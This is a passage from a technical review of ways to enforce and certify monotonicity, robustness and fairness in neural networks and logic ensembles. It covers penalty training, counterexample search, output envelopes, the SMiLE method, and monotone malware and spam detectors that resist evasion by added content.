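and the minimum is at a = 1 + 2/(2 + λ). This is about 1.17 for λ = 10 and 1.002 for λ = 1,000, but it is above 1 for every λ. As a approaches 1, the gradient of the squared penalty shrinks to zero, while the data still pull a upward.

One solution is to penalise every slope below a small positive margin b, using max(0, b − slope)². With b = 0.1, the minimum in the example moves to a = (4 + 0.9λ)/(2 + λ), which is at most 1 when λ ≥ 20.

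Liu and colleagues also add a small positive constant b, but the formula they print is

max(b, −slope)².

The stated aim was to raise the smallest slope above zero, but max(b, −slope)² equals b² for any slope above −b, so training has no incentive to raise the slope further. In the example with b = 0.1, training stops at a = 1.1 for every λ of 18 or more, which leaves a slope of −0.1 beyond x = 1. Reversing the sign of b doesn't fix the formula, because max(−b, −slope)² would pull small positive slopes down towards 0. Given the stated aim, the intended formula was presumably max(0, b − slope)².

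*Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) uses a penalty of that form for a different property, the "monotone operator" property from optimisation theory, and applies it to an eigenvalue instead of a slope.

Another solution is to leave the penalty unsquared, as *GC-ART* does, so that its gradient doesn't fade. In the example, the objective becomes (a − 2)² + ½λ(a − 1) for a ≥ 1, and training reaches exactly a = 1 if λ is at least 4. But the slope is then exactly 0, which leaves no room for rounding errors in the check.

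A margin can also help to prove monotonicity. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) trains a network to have slopes of at least ε at every training input. If a slope is at least ε at an input and can't change by more than K per unit of distance, it stays non-negative within a distance of ε/K of that input. If such neighbourhoods cover the whole domain, the network is monotone. This reasoning requires a smooth activation, because the slopes of a ReLU network jump. After training, the method runs a certification algorithm called LipVor. If certification fails, further training on points outside the dataset is meant to make it succeed.

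### Training until the check passes

Liu and colleagues combine their penalty with the exact check of the smallest slope:

1. Train the network with λ = 1.
2. Compute the smallest slope over the box, or a lower bound on it.
3. If the result is at least 0, stop. Otherwise multiply λ by 10 and return to step 1.

When a large λ makes training fail, they lower the learning rate until it succeeds. In deep networks, they apply the penalty to each of the two-layer blocks described earlier.

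This could restrict how the network uses the free features, so only half of the neurons at the end of each block are constrained. The other half have no connections from the monotone features, so they can't break the order. This layer is also limited to 20 neurons, because the samples for the next block have to cover one dimension per neuron.

If the loop stops, the network is certified on the whole box, up to the solver's tolerance, even if the samples covered the box poorly. Sartor and colleagues list this method among those that don't guarantee monotonicity, which is true of the penalty alone but not of a network that has passed the check. They also object that certification can require a prohibitive amount of computation. This does apply here, since the loop may run the solver many times.

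The loop isn't guaranteed to stop, and reviewers of the paper by Liu and colleagues raised this concern. In the running example, it never stops without a margin or with the margin as printed. With a correct margin, it still might never stop, even if training always finds the exact minimum of L + λR.

To see why, suppose that some network g with the same architecture has slopes of at least b everywhere. Its penalty is 0, so its combined loss is L(g). The trained network's combined loss is no higher, which means that its penalty R is at most L(g)/λ. Every input with a negative slope adds more than b² to the average, so the share of such inputs is at most

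L(g)/(λb²).

For example, with L(g) = 1, b = 0.1 and λ = 10,000, at most 1% of the box has a negative slope. Multiplying λ by 10 divides this limit by 10, but no finite λ makes it 0, and the exact check fails if any violation remains. In two networks that Liu and colleagues tracked, the smallest slope generally rose with λ.

One reviewer asked why raising λ should help at all. If training used the same samples throughout, the penalty on them could be zero even though the network fails the check. Since any λ times zero is still zero, training could return to the same network. The authors replied that they draw new samples at every step, and the reviewer raised the paper's score. (Their reply gave 512 samples per step, but the published paper gives 1,024.)

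New samples help only if some of them land in the violating region, and a larger λ doesn't make that more likely. Drawing more samples after a failed check, as the reviewer suggests, addresses this more directly. When the solver finds a negative slope, it also finds an input where that slope occurs, which could be added to the next round of training.

### Training on counterexamples

Sivaraman and colleagues do use a solver to find inputs for training, though they search for falls in the output rather than for negative slopes. For each training input x, their program looks for two counterexamples that agree with x on the free features:

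- the lower input with the largest output, if that output is above f(x);
- the higher input with the smallest output, if that output is below f(x).

These inputs don't have known labels, so the method assigns labels to them. For classification, each counterexample gets the label of x. For regression, x and its counterexamples all get the average of the network's outputs at those points.

For example, f_2 outputs 0.5 at x = 1.5. The largest output at a lower input is 1, at x = 1, and the smallest output at a higher input is 0, at x = 2. The average output is 0.5, so all three inputs get this label. Training on them lowers the peak at x = 1 and raises the output at x = 2, but it also pulls the function towards a flat line, even if the true relationship rises. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the program recomputes the counterexamples for every batch in every epoch (pass through the data).

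The program could instead search for the worst pair anywhere in the domain. Sivaraman and colleagues decided against this because the search takes longer and may return inputs that don't resemble real data.

Experiments with the method covered four datasets, including Auto MPG, where the network predicts a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon, which should fall as weight, engine displacement or horsepower rises. With ordinary training, up to half of the Auto MPG inputs had a counterexample, and on one of the datasets up to 98% did. Training on counterexamples reduced the number at test inputs by 62% on average. It removed all of them in some cases but not in general, and even finding none at the test inputs would not certify that the network is monotone.

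Wurm calls this kind of repair a reasonable response to the hardness of checking because it replaces a co-NP-complete check with an incremental search. That search can also be hard. If every feature is monotone and x is the highest corner of the box, every other input is below x, so finding the largest output among them means maximising the network over the whole box, which is NP-hard.

### Correcting the output at prediction time

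Sivaraman and colleagues get their guarantee from a second method, which leaves the trained network as it is and corrects each prediction. It replaces f(x) by one of two values:

- the upper envelope f_up(x), the largest f(z) over all z in the box with z ≤ x on the monotone features and z = x on the free ones;
- the lower envelope f_low(x), the smallest f(z) over all z in the box with z ≥ x on the monotone features and z = x on the free ones.

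In both cases, z may be x itself, so the prediction stays the same if x has no counterexample of the relevant kind.

Both envelopes are monotone for any network. If x′ is at or below x″ and the two have the same free features, then every z at or below x′ is also at or below x″. The maximum that defines the upper envelope at x″ therefore includes every input considered at x′, so f_up(x′) ≤ f_up(x″). Similarly, every z at or above x″ is also at or above x′. The minimum that defines the lower envelope at x′ includes every input considered at x″, so f_low(x′) ≤ f_low(x″).

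At x = 2, f_2 outputs 0. Its largest output at any lower input is 1, at x = 1, so the upper envelope gives 1. No input is higher than 2, so the lower envelope gives 0. Over the whole domain, the upper envelope is min(x, 1). Because f_2 ends at 0 and no output at a lower input may exceed that, the lower envelope is 0 everywhere and discards everything the network has learned. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope has the smaller error on the training data.

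Averaging the two envelopes would minimize the largest change to any prediction. Let v be the network's largest violation. The upper envelope raises a prediction by at most v and the lower one reduces it by at most v, so their average moves it by at most v/2. No monotone function can do better, because at the worst pair the lower input's output exceeds the higher input's by v, and putting the two in order requires moving at least one of them by at least v/2. For f_2, the average is ½·min(x, 1), which differs from f_2 by at most 0.5. Averaging requires two searches per prediction instead of one.

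With several monotone features, the search must change them together. For example, ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with both features between 0 and 1, outputs 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at the other three corners. If the search lowers one feature while the other stays fixed, it can reach (0, 0) from (1, 0), so the corrected output there is 1. From (1, 1), it reaches only points where the output is 0, so the corrected output falls from 1 to 0 as x₂ increases. A joint search can reach (0, 0) from every input, so the corrected output is 1 everywhere.

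This example also shows a weakness of the upper envelope. A single false peak at a low input raises the prediction for every higher input, and there may be no training data near the peak to correct it.

### Accuracy and time per prediction

In Sivaraman and colleagues' tests, the envelope hardly changed accuracy. The table shows mean squared errors on test data, where lower is better. "Both" means the envelope of a network retrained on counterexamples. Boston Housing is the house-price dataset mentioned earlier.

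| Dataset and monotone features | Original network | Envelope only | Counterexample training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, weight | 9.33 | 9.19 | 9.04 | 8.92 |
| Auto MPG, displacement | 9.33 | 9.63 | 9.08 | 9.11 |
| Auto MPG, weight and displacement | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.86 | 8.89 |
| Boston Housing, rooms | 14.37 | 14.19 | 12.24 | 11.54 |
| Boston Housing, crime rate | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 |

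Most of the improvement comes from counterexample training. The results are averages over three random splits of the data, with standard deviations between about 2 and 3.4, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the two classification datasets, the envelope left accuracy at 85% (heart disease) and 84% (Adult). Counterexample training with the envelope raised accuracy on heart disease to 86% or 87%, depending on the features, and left it at 84% on Adult.

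They also tested the combined method after adding false examples to the training data, which they made by copying 1% of the records and changing the copies to contradict the expected order. The method still had a lower error than the original network on both regression datasets. On Auto MPG with weight as the monotone feature, for example, it reduced the error from 13.54 to 10.50.

The correction runs a solver for every prediction. On Auto MPG, this added a few seconds per prediction. Finding the worst pair over the whole domain took 48.29 minutes for one monotone feature, because that search has two unknown inputs and the correction has only one. The time per prediction grows with network size, and much less with the number of monotone features. At three seconds each, a million predictions would take about 35 days on one machine.

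The guarantee also depends on the solver finding the true maximum each time. If a time limit stops the search early at x″ but not at x′, the corrected output at x″ can be lower than the output at x′. If the solver always gets within τ of the true maximum, the corrected output can fall by at most τ between any two ordered inputs. Unlike the tolerances on small steps, these errors don't add up, because the true envelope never falls.

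### Correcting a function without seeing its formula

The solver needs the network's weights. *Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity* (Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos, 2020) studies the same upper envelope for a function that we can only query. That function measures the quality of an algorithm's solutions, so a higher value is always better and the envelope can only improve the average. This guarantee doesn't carry over to a network's predictions, because a score that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low.

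The direct method evaluates the function on a grid and takes the largest value at any lower grid point. For d features, it uses about (d/ε)^d queries to keep the average loss below ε. With 13 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10²⁷ queries.

Gergatsouli and colleagues reduce this number by correcting the points in random order. For one feature, the algorithm keeps each new value if it fits the values already fixed on either side, and otherwise moves it to the nearest value that fits. If f_2 is corrected at only x = 1 and x = 2, both values become 1 when x = 1 comes first and 0 when x = 2 does. The average over the two orders is 0.5, the same as the original average. To correct one output, the algorithm only needs to evaluate the points that can affect that output. The number of queries then grows with the logarithm of d/ε, raised to the power d.

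This is still exponential in the number of features, and they prove that no black-box method that never exceeds the upper envelope can avoid this without losing quality. For any such method that makes fewer than exponentially many queries, some function of d yes/no inputs has an average close to 1, but its corrected version has an average close to 0.

A weaker requirement needs fewer queries. Gergatsouli and colleagues call a function marginally monotone if its average over all the other features never falls as one feature rises. The number of queries needed for this property grows only polynomially with d. In a credit model, marginal monotonicity would guarantee only that the average score never falls as income rises, so a particular applicant's score could still fall after a pay rise.

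## Enforcing any pair property with trained upper and lower bounds

An exact check has to encode the whole network, so larger networks take the solver more work. SMiLE, a training method by Francobaldi and colleagues, leaves most of the network out of the problem given to the solver. It works for any property that fits the template of input and output windows.

### A large network between two small ones

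SMiLE divides a network into two parts. The backbone h, which can be of any size, turns the input x into a short list of numbers called the embedding. A linear layer g turns the embedding into the output. Two small networks, h_low and h_up, compute a lower and an upper limit for each number in the embedding. Before the embedding reaches g, a clipping step moves any number outside its limits to the nearer limit:

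f(x) = g(clip(h(x))), where clip(z) = max(h_low(x), min(h_up(x), z)).

The limits at x form a box that always contains the clipped embedding, so the search for counterexample pairs doesn't need the backbone. The integer program includes h_low, h_up and g, and the solver may choose any embedding z′ in the box at x′ and any z″ in the box at x″. If no choice violates the property, the network satisfies it whatever the backbone computes.

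This can make the program much smaller. For MNIST digits, the backbone has six convolutional layers and about 2,400 ReLU neurons, so two copies would need about 4,800 switches. The embedding has eight numbers and the small networks are linear, so SMiLE's program needs only 17 switches. Sixteen handle cases where a lower limit exceeds its upper limit, and one selects which output bound to test. The saving is smaller in the monotonicity experiments, where two copies of the backbone would need 320 switches and SMiLE needs 145, because each small network has 32 ReLU neurons of its own.

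The check is sound but not complete, because the solver may choose embeddings that the backbone never produces. For example, suppose the embedding is a single number on [0, 2], g(z) = z, and the limits are 0.4x and 0.4x + 0.3. If the backbone computes min(x, 1), the clipped network is monotone, since minima and maxima of increasing functions are increasing. But at x′ = x″ = 1 the solver can choose z′ = 0.7 and z″ = 0.4, so it reports a violation of 0.3, as it would for any other backbone.

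### Pretraining, training and repair

With ordinary starting weights, h_up tends to fall below h_low. The clipping formula then returns h_low whatever the backbone computes, so the backbone gets no gradient from the prediction error and training fails.

Pretraining prevents this by fitting four networks to the data at once: the complete network f, and g applied directly to the output of each of h, h_low and h_up. It also adds a penalty when the backbone's embedding lies outside the limits. According to Francobaldi's thesis, pretraining for accuracy alone produces boxes that are wide at some inputs and narrow at others. Shrinking the wide boxes later makes the limits cross where the boxes are already narrow.

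The main training phase begins with a search for a counterexample pair. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ_box·(penalty for leaving the limits) + λ·V,

where V is the violation of the current counterexample. The weight λ_box is fixed, but λ starts at 0 and rises after every step by an amount proportional to V. A violation that persists therefore counts for more and more. V is not squared, so its gradient does not fade as the violation approaches zero.

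Because g is linear, the worst embeddings lie at corners of their boxes. SMiLE records which limits define those corners, such as "upper limit at x′, lower limit at x″", and recalculates the violation after each step as the boxes move. The gradient of V then changes g and the small networks directly, but not the backbone. Storing the embeddings as fixed numbers could hide a violation. Suppose the box at x′ is [1.0, 1.3], the box at x″ is [0.9, 1.2] and g(z) = z. The worst choice is z′ = 1.3 and z″ = 0.9, a violation of 0.4. If SMiLE stored the number 1.3, lowering the upper limit at x′ to 1.29 would put the stored embedding outside its box and appear to resolve the counterexample, although a violation of 0.39 would remain.

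SMiLE keeps a counterexample until training has resolved it, and only then searches for another. The solver stops as soon as it finds any counterexample, not necessarily the worst, or proves that none exists. If it has done neither within the time limit, it continues with twice the limit. In the MNIST and fairness experiments, the first limit was two seconds and the solver could run for up to eight rounds.

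Small violations usually remain after the main phase. The repair phase alternates between searching for a counterexample and adjusting g and the small networks to remove it. It uses no training data and instead keeps the weights close to their previous values by penalising the squared distance from them. If the solver proves that no counterexample is left, the network is certified.

An earlier version of SMiLE, for properties of single inputs, repaired only g. Repairing g alone failed for pair properties because the solver can choose opposite corners of wide boxes, and only a nearly constant g keeps the resulting outputs close together. The new version also narrows the boxes.

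### When repair does not reach zero

If the repair phase reaches its limit before the solver proves that no counterexample exists, SMiLE returns the solver's upper bound on the violation, B. For monotonicity, a valid bound of B = 0.03 would mean that raising the monotone features never lowers the output by more than 0.03. A positive B doesn't prove that the output ever falls, because the bound may come from embeddings that the backbone never produces or from a search that ran out of time.

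In the printed algorithm, B may not hold for the network that SMiLE returns. In each round, the solver computes B before the repair changes the weights. If the last round ends with a repair, B therefore applies to the network before that repair, and removing one counterexample can make another worse. One more search after the last repair would fix this. The published experiments aren't affected, because every reported SMiLE model reached zero violation.

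### Two constants that must differ

The program has to measure how far the output difference lies outside its window. Let D = g(z′) − g(z″), let [r, s] be the output window, and let M be the switching constant. The solver maximises γ subject to

- γ ≤ D − s + M·b
- γ ≤ r − D + M·(1 − b)

where the switch b is 0 or 1. With b = 0, the first constraint measures how far D is above the window, and M should make the second idle. With b = 1, the second measures how far D is below the window. There is a counterexample if γ can be positive. (Solvers can't enforce a strict inequality, so in practice γ must reach a small threshold, and "zero violation" means that no violation reaches it.)

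For robustness, the window is [−ε, ε]. If D exceeds ε by v, setting b = 0 gives γ ≤ v and γ ≤ M − 2ε − v. The second constraint has no effect when M ≥ 2ε + 2v, so any sufficiently large M works.

For monotonicity, the window is [−S, 0], where S is the slack constant. If the output falls by v, then D = v, and setting b = 0 gives

γ ≤ v and γ ≤ M − S − v.

Francobaldi and colleagues write M for both constants. If the constants are equal, the second constraint becomes γ ≤ −v, so γ can't be positive. Setting b = 1 doesn't allow a positive γ either, because the second constraint is then γ ≤ −S − v. The solver therefore reports that there is no counterexample, however far the output falls.

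In the running example f_2, the pair (1, 2) has v = 1, and S = 4 is a safe slack constant. With M = 4 and b = 0, the constraints are γ ≤ 1 and γ ≤ −1, so the program misses the violation. With M = 6, both constraints are γ ≤ 1, and the program measures the violation correctly.

In general, M must be at least S + 2v, where v is the largest violation. A value between S and S + 2v can hide part of the violation. With M = 5, the solver's best choice for f_2 is a pair whose outputs differ by ½, where both constraints allow γ = ½, so it reports half of the true violation. Making M larger solves the problem, but monotonicity doesn't need the second constraint. The program can maximise γ subject to γ ≤ D alone, without b or either constant.

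The printed program also uses M in the constraints that keep each embedding in its box. In those constraints, M must be at least as large as the widest gap between the two limits, or the program can produce a false proof.

### What a proof of monotonicity does to the backbone

Francobaldi and colleagues note that leaving out the backbone can make SMiLE enforce a property more strictly than necessary. For monotonicity, if the constants are correct and the solver proves that no counterexample exists, their formulas imply that the backbone has no effect on the output of a network with zero violation. The paper doesn't state this consequence.

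To see why, take a pair with x′ = x″ = x, which the input window for monotonicity allows. Both embeddings then come from the same box, but the solver still chooses them separately. Write g(z) = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + c. The largest possible output difference is

W(x) = Σᵢ |wᵢ|·(width of the box at x in component i),

which the solver gets by choosing opposite corners. Zero violation requires W(x) = 0 at every x. For each component, either wᵢ is 0 and g ignores it, or the two limits coincide or have crossed, and the clipping step returns h_low. The output is therefore g(h_low(x)), whatever the backbone computes. This is the weakness of bounding the two copies separately, applied to the embedding instead of the output.

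In the earlier example with limits 0.4x and 0.4x + 0.3, W(x) is 0.3 everywhere. Training can reach zero violation only by closing this gap, and the output then equals the common limit. Pretraining is meant to avoid this, because the backbone can't learn from prediction errors where the limits coincide or cross.

With a solver threshold of τ, the backbone can still change the output by slightly less than τ. If SMiLE stops with a valid positive bound B, the backbone can change the output at any input by at most B. A tighter certificate therefore means the backbone can change the output less.

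Robustness and fairness allow a positive tolerance ε, so they require only W(x) ≤ ε. This tolerance must cover changes from both the backbone and the small networks. If ε = 0.75 and the backbone can move the score by 0.5 at every input, the midpoint of the score's allowed range can shift by only 0.25 between two inputs in the same window. With ε = 0, either property would remove the backbone's influence, as monotonicity does.

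A weaker order requirement would also allow a valid proof with a working backbone. In the example, the upper limit at x′ is no higher than the lower limit at x″ whenever x″ is at least 0.75 above x′, so the input window [−2, −0.75] would give such a proof. The output could still decrease between inputs less than 0.75 apart, so the network would be monotone only over larger steps.

### Nine curves with one input

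Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine functions of one input,

y = x + α·sin(ωx), with α equal to 2, 3 or 4 and ω equal to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

The slope is 1 + αω·cos(ωx), which is never negative when αω ≤ 1. The function with α = 2 and ω = 0.4 is already monotone because αω = 0.8. The other eight functions decrease over part of the input range if it is wide enough.

All nine models reached zero violation. In the conference version by Francobaldi and colleagues, R² ranges from 0.83 to 0.99, with six values of at least 0.94. Even the best possible monotone fit would have R² below 1 on a curve that falls. The paper doesn't compare these models with that fit or with any other monotone network, so the scores don't show how much SMiLE itself reduces accuracy.

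The size of the fall varies greatly. For α = 4 and ω = 0.8, the curve falls by about 4.5 in each period. The paper plots an example with α = 2 and ω = 0.6, and Francobaldi and colleagues describe such data as substantially violating monotonicity. But that curve falls by only 0.26 in each period, while its net rise per period is 10.5. The first fall runs from about x = 4.3 to x = 6.2. A monotone function can stay within 0.13 of the curve everywhere.

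The scores also suggest that the two constants differed in the experiments. If they had been equal, the solver would have reported no counterexample from the start, and training would have fitted the curves with no penalty for falls. A network with 160 hidden neurons should then fit even the steepest of these smooth curves almost perfectly. An R² of 0.83 therefore suggests that the penalty was active, although poor training could also explain it.

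If the constants did differ, the collapse argument applies to all nine models, and their outputs come from h_low and g alone. High R² values don't count against this, because a network with one input and 32 hidden ReLU neurons can fit a simple rising curve well. Such a network is also easy to check for monotonicity without SMiLE, because its slope can change at no more than 32 points, which leaves at most 33 slopes to calculate.

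### Robust digit detection

Francobaldi and colleagues trained 15 SMiLE models to detect the digit zero in MNIST images, using five values of δ (the largest change to any pixel) and three values of ε (the largest permitted change in the score). They compared these models with an ordinary network and CROWN-IBP, a training method that uses fast bounds to penalise possible changes of class near each training image.

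The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. "Attacked" means accuracy after a search for harmful changes to each image, and "verified" counts only correct predictions that provably stay the same under every change up to δ. The SMiLE figures are averages over the three values of ε.

| δ | Model | Unchanged images | Attacked | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
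| 0.01 | CROWN-IBP | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | SMiLE | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 66.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | SMiLE | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.6% |

The ordinary network has a verified accuracy of 0% because it has no way to certify its predictions. SMiLE's 90.6% at δ = 0.1 is little better than a network could get by always answering "not zero". That network would be right about 90% of the time, because each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, and no attack could change its answer.

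CROWN-IBP promotes robustness around the training images and must run a verifier on each new image. SMiLE proves global robustness in advance, so it can certify a new prediction by checking whether the score is above ε or below −ε. Certifying predictions on the test images took 0.03 seconds with SMiLE and 11.20 seconds with CROWN-IBP. Training took an average of 7,717 seconds for SMiLE, 14,138 for CROWN-IBP and 136 for the ordinary network.

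The architecture also limits the backbone, which can change decisions only on images that SMiLE leaves uncertified. Let L(x) be the lowest score that g can produce from the box at x. The full network's score lies between L(x) and L(x) + ε. If that score is above ε, L(x) is positive, and if it is below −ε, L(x) is negative, so L gives the same decision as the full network on every certified image. L depends only on g and the small networks. In this experiment the small networks are linear, so L is a linear classifier unless the limits cross.

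Francobaldi's thesis reports results separately for each value of ε. At δ = 0.1, accuracy on unchanged images was 97.2% for ε = 1.25 and 94.4% for ε = 0.75. The difference must come from how well training worked, because the best possible accuracy is the same for both values. Multiplying g by 5/3 turns a model certified for ε = 0.75 into one certified for ε = 1.25 that makes the same decisions and certifies the same images, and dividing by 5/3 does the reverse.

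### Fairness across race

The fairness experiments used three datasets: COMPAS (3,168 records), a law school admission dataset (67,578 records), and a dataset on crime rates in 1,198 American communities. Race, the protected feature, was binary. For individuals, it indicated whether the person was Caucasian, and for communities, whether more than 6% of residents were not Caucasian. Francobaldi and colleagues trained a SMiLE model on each dataset for each of five values of ε.

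They compared these models with an ordinary network and with CertiFair, which adds a fairness penalty based on bounds over the whole input domain. For each test record, they switched the value of race and measured how much the output changed. SMiLE had a smaller largest change than the ordinary network on all three datasets. It was also more accurate than CertiFair, and its largest change was generally the same or smaller.

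Every SMiLE model reached zero violation, so the limit ε applies to all possible records, not just the test data. CertiFair's penalty encourages the same property over the whole domain but doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies it. The limit also constrains SMiLE's backbone, which can change a prediction, such as the crime rate, by no more than ε at any input.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a network that doesn't receive race as an input. Such a network would give the same output for two records that differ only in race, so it would satisfy the property with ε = 0 without a solver. Its predictions could still depend on race through related features such as income or neighbourhood, but SMiLE's guarantee doesn't rule that out either.

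## Monotone classifiers as a defence against evasion

A malware detector gives each program a score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold τ. To evade it, an attacker changes a malicious program until the score drops below τ, while keeping the program working. The changes can be large because, unlike changes to a photograph, they don't have to escape human notice. A bound on the effect of small changes, such as global robustness, is therefore of little use. But attackers mostly add content, since removing it can break the program, and monotonicity protects against additions of any size.

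### The guarantee and its conditions

Let x′ be the features of the original program and x″ the features after the attack. If the attacker can only raise features, then x′ ≤ x″. If the score f is monotone and the detector caught the original, then

f(x″) ≥ f(x′) ≥ τ,

so the detector still catches the program. This holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the detector.

The guarantee is one-sided, because added content can still push a harmless program's score above τ. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, consider this acceptable because people who write harmless programs do not want to set off an alarm.

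The guarantee holds only if adding content never lowers a feature's value. Counts meet this condition, as do yes/no features that record whether something is present, but proportions do not. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features that includes normalised histograms of the characters in a file's readable text. If 20 of 100 characters are percent signs, adding 100 other characters lowers their share from 20% to 10%, and a monotone score may then fall.

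The defence also requires that the attacker cannot remove or disguise content. Packing, for example, compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, which hides many of the features a detector would read from the file. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed programs to dynamic analysis, which runs a program in a controlled environment and records what it does.

Finally, the detector must have caught the original program. A detector that scores every file 0 is monotone and impossible to evade, but it never catches anything.

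Monotonicity also makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose a harmless program has all the features of a malicious one, plus some others. Its score is then at least as high, so the detector must either miss the malicious program or flag the harmless one. An ordinary detector could avoid both errors by treating the extra features as signs of harmlessness, but an attacker could then add those features to malware.

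### Non-negative networks in 2018

Fleshman and colleagues tested this defence on two malware detectors and a spam filter. One detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The other detector and the spam filter used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The detector's features recorded which six-byte sequences occur in a file, and the spam filter's recorded which of the 10,000 most common words occur in a message. The researchers trained each model once in the ordinary way and once with non-negative weights, which make a model monotone. They then attacked the models with full knowledge of the weights, but only by adding content.

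In the table, "evaded" is the share of attacked files or messages that escaped detection. The last two columns describe performance without an attack.

| Model | Weights | Evaded | Accuracy | Malware or spam detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Any sign | 95.4% | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| MalConv | Non-negative | 0.6% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Byte sequences | Any sign | 100% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Byte sequences | Non-negative | 0% | 91.1% | 88.5% |
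| Spam, 2006 data | Any sign | 100% | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| Spam, 2006 data | Non-negative | 0% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| Spam, 2007 data | Any sign | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Spam, 2007 data | Non-negative | 0% | 93.6% | 94.0% |

In theory, the non-negative MalConv should also have had an evasion rate of 0%. The remaining 0.6% came from the way it handles file length. MalConv pads every file to 2.1 million bytes with a special end-of-file value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average than harmless ones, so the network learned to treat padding as a weak sign of malware. Any bytes the attacker added, even random ones, replaced some of the padding and so removed some of this evidence. Although the network's weights were non-negative, its input did not satisfy the first condition. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding's internal representation at zero, so that it can't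 count as evidence.

They also argue that the loss of accuracy is easy to accept because it consists mostly of missed malware, which antivirus companies prefer to false alarms. Their figures support this for malware. With either kind of weights, MalConv raised about 9 false alarms for every 100 malicious files in the test data. But for spam, false alarms rose from about 3 to 8 per 100 spam messages on the 2006 data, and from 0.1 to 4 on the 2007 data.

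One of Fleshman and colleagues' theoretical claims is too strong. They write that a network needs non-negative weights only in its last layer, as long as that layer's inputs are also non-negative. But suppose m counts suspicious features and b counts harmless-looking ones. The network ReLU(m − b), with an output weight of 1, meets both requirements, yet adding harmless-looking content can lower its score. They avoided this problem in their malware experiments by constraining every layer.

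They propose limiting the loss of accuracy by using an ordinary model in normal operation and switching to the monotone one when there are signs of an attack. The guarantee would then depend on noticing the attack. It would be safer to run both models and raise an alarm whenever either one does. Every file that the monotone model catches would stay caught, but the combination would raise the false alarms of both models.

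### Scores that only rise while a program runs

Monotone classifiers can also be used in dynamic analysis. As a program runs, its log of events grows, so a monotone detector's score cannot fall. An ordinary detector may classify a program as malicious at one moment and harmless at the next, which makes it hard to decide when to stop the program.

*Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) describes such a detector, built at the antivirus company Kaspersky. The detector finds patterns of events and arguments in the log and turns each pattern into a list of numbers, using only non-negative weights. It then takes the largest value at each position across these lists and passes the results to a monotone classifier. An earlier version also used the minimum and the average, but one new pattern can lower either of these.

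They trained the models on 2.9 million logs and tested them on another 1.2 million. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random malicious program gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

| Classifier | AUC, complete logs | AUC, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Not monotone | 0.999998 | 0.511 |
| Monotone, linear | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Monotone, deep network | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Monotone, minimum of maxima | 0.994 | 0.994 |

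On complete logs, the best monotone model puts about 6 in 1,000 pairs of programs in the wrong order, compared with 2 in a million for the ordinary model. Real-time detection depends on the highest score a program reaches while it runs. By this measure the ordinary model is hardly better than guessing, because harmless programs also look malicious at some point. Chistyakov and colleagues calculated this figure on only 1,000 logs because it is slow to compute. A monotone model's highest score is always its final one, so its results are the same in both columns.

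In one example, a program encrypted a user's files one after another, and the monotone score crossed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program there would have saved the remaining files. The researchers did not attack their detector, so only the proof supports the claim that it resists added activity.

### Five proved properties

Monotonicity doesn't help when an attacker can freely replace a feature's value, as a spammer can with the text of a profile. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines four more pair properties. It calls a feature low-cost if an attacker can change it without much time, effort or money.

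| Property | Requirement for every pair of inputs |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The score never falls as a chosen feature rises (or never rises, if the order is reversed) |
| Stability | Changing a low-cost feature to any value moves the score by at most a fixed amount |
| High confidence | If the probability of malice is at least 98%, changing low-cost features can't remove the alarm |
| Redundancy | To remove such an alarm, an attacker must change low-cost features in several groups at once |
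| Small neighbourhood | Global robustness, with each feature's change measured in standard deviations |

Chen and colleagues proved these properties for logic ensembles, which are not neural networks. A logic ensemble is a list of rules, and each rule adds a number to the score when all its conditions hold. For example, a rule might lower the score of a website that uses at most one background process. Every decision tree can be written in this form.

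To check a property, Chen and colleagues use a two-copy integer program whose 0/1 variables record which conditions and rules hold. If the solver finds a violating pair, training continues with an added constraint that the pair's scores satisfy the property. This repeats, with constraints accumulating, until the solver proves that no violating pair remains. Training fails if the constraints contradict each other.

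The researchers chose the direction of each monotone feature partly by how much evasion would cost. A Twitter account's spam score must never rise as the account gains followers, because fake accounts with many followers are expensive. A spammer can still lower the score by buying followers, so monotonicity here makes evasion more expensive but does not prevent it.

On a dataset of 40,000 Twitter accounts, they compared their models with ordinary boosted trees and with several monotone designs:

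| Model | Spam accounts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Network with non-negative weights | 78.3% | 2.5% |
| Network built from integrals | 86.0% | 3.9% |
| Logic ensemble, monotonicity only | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Logic ensemble, all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

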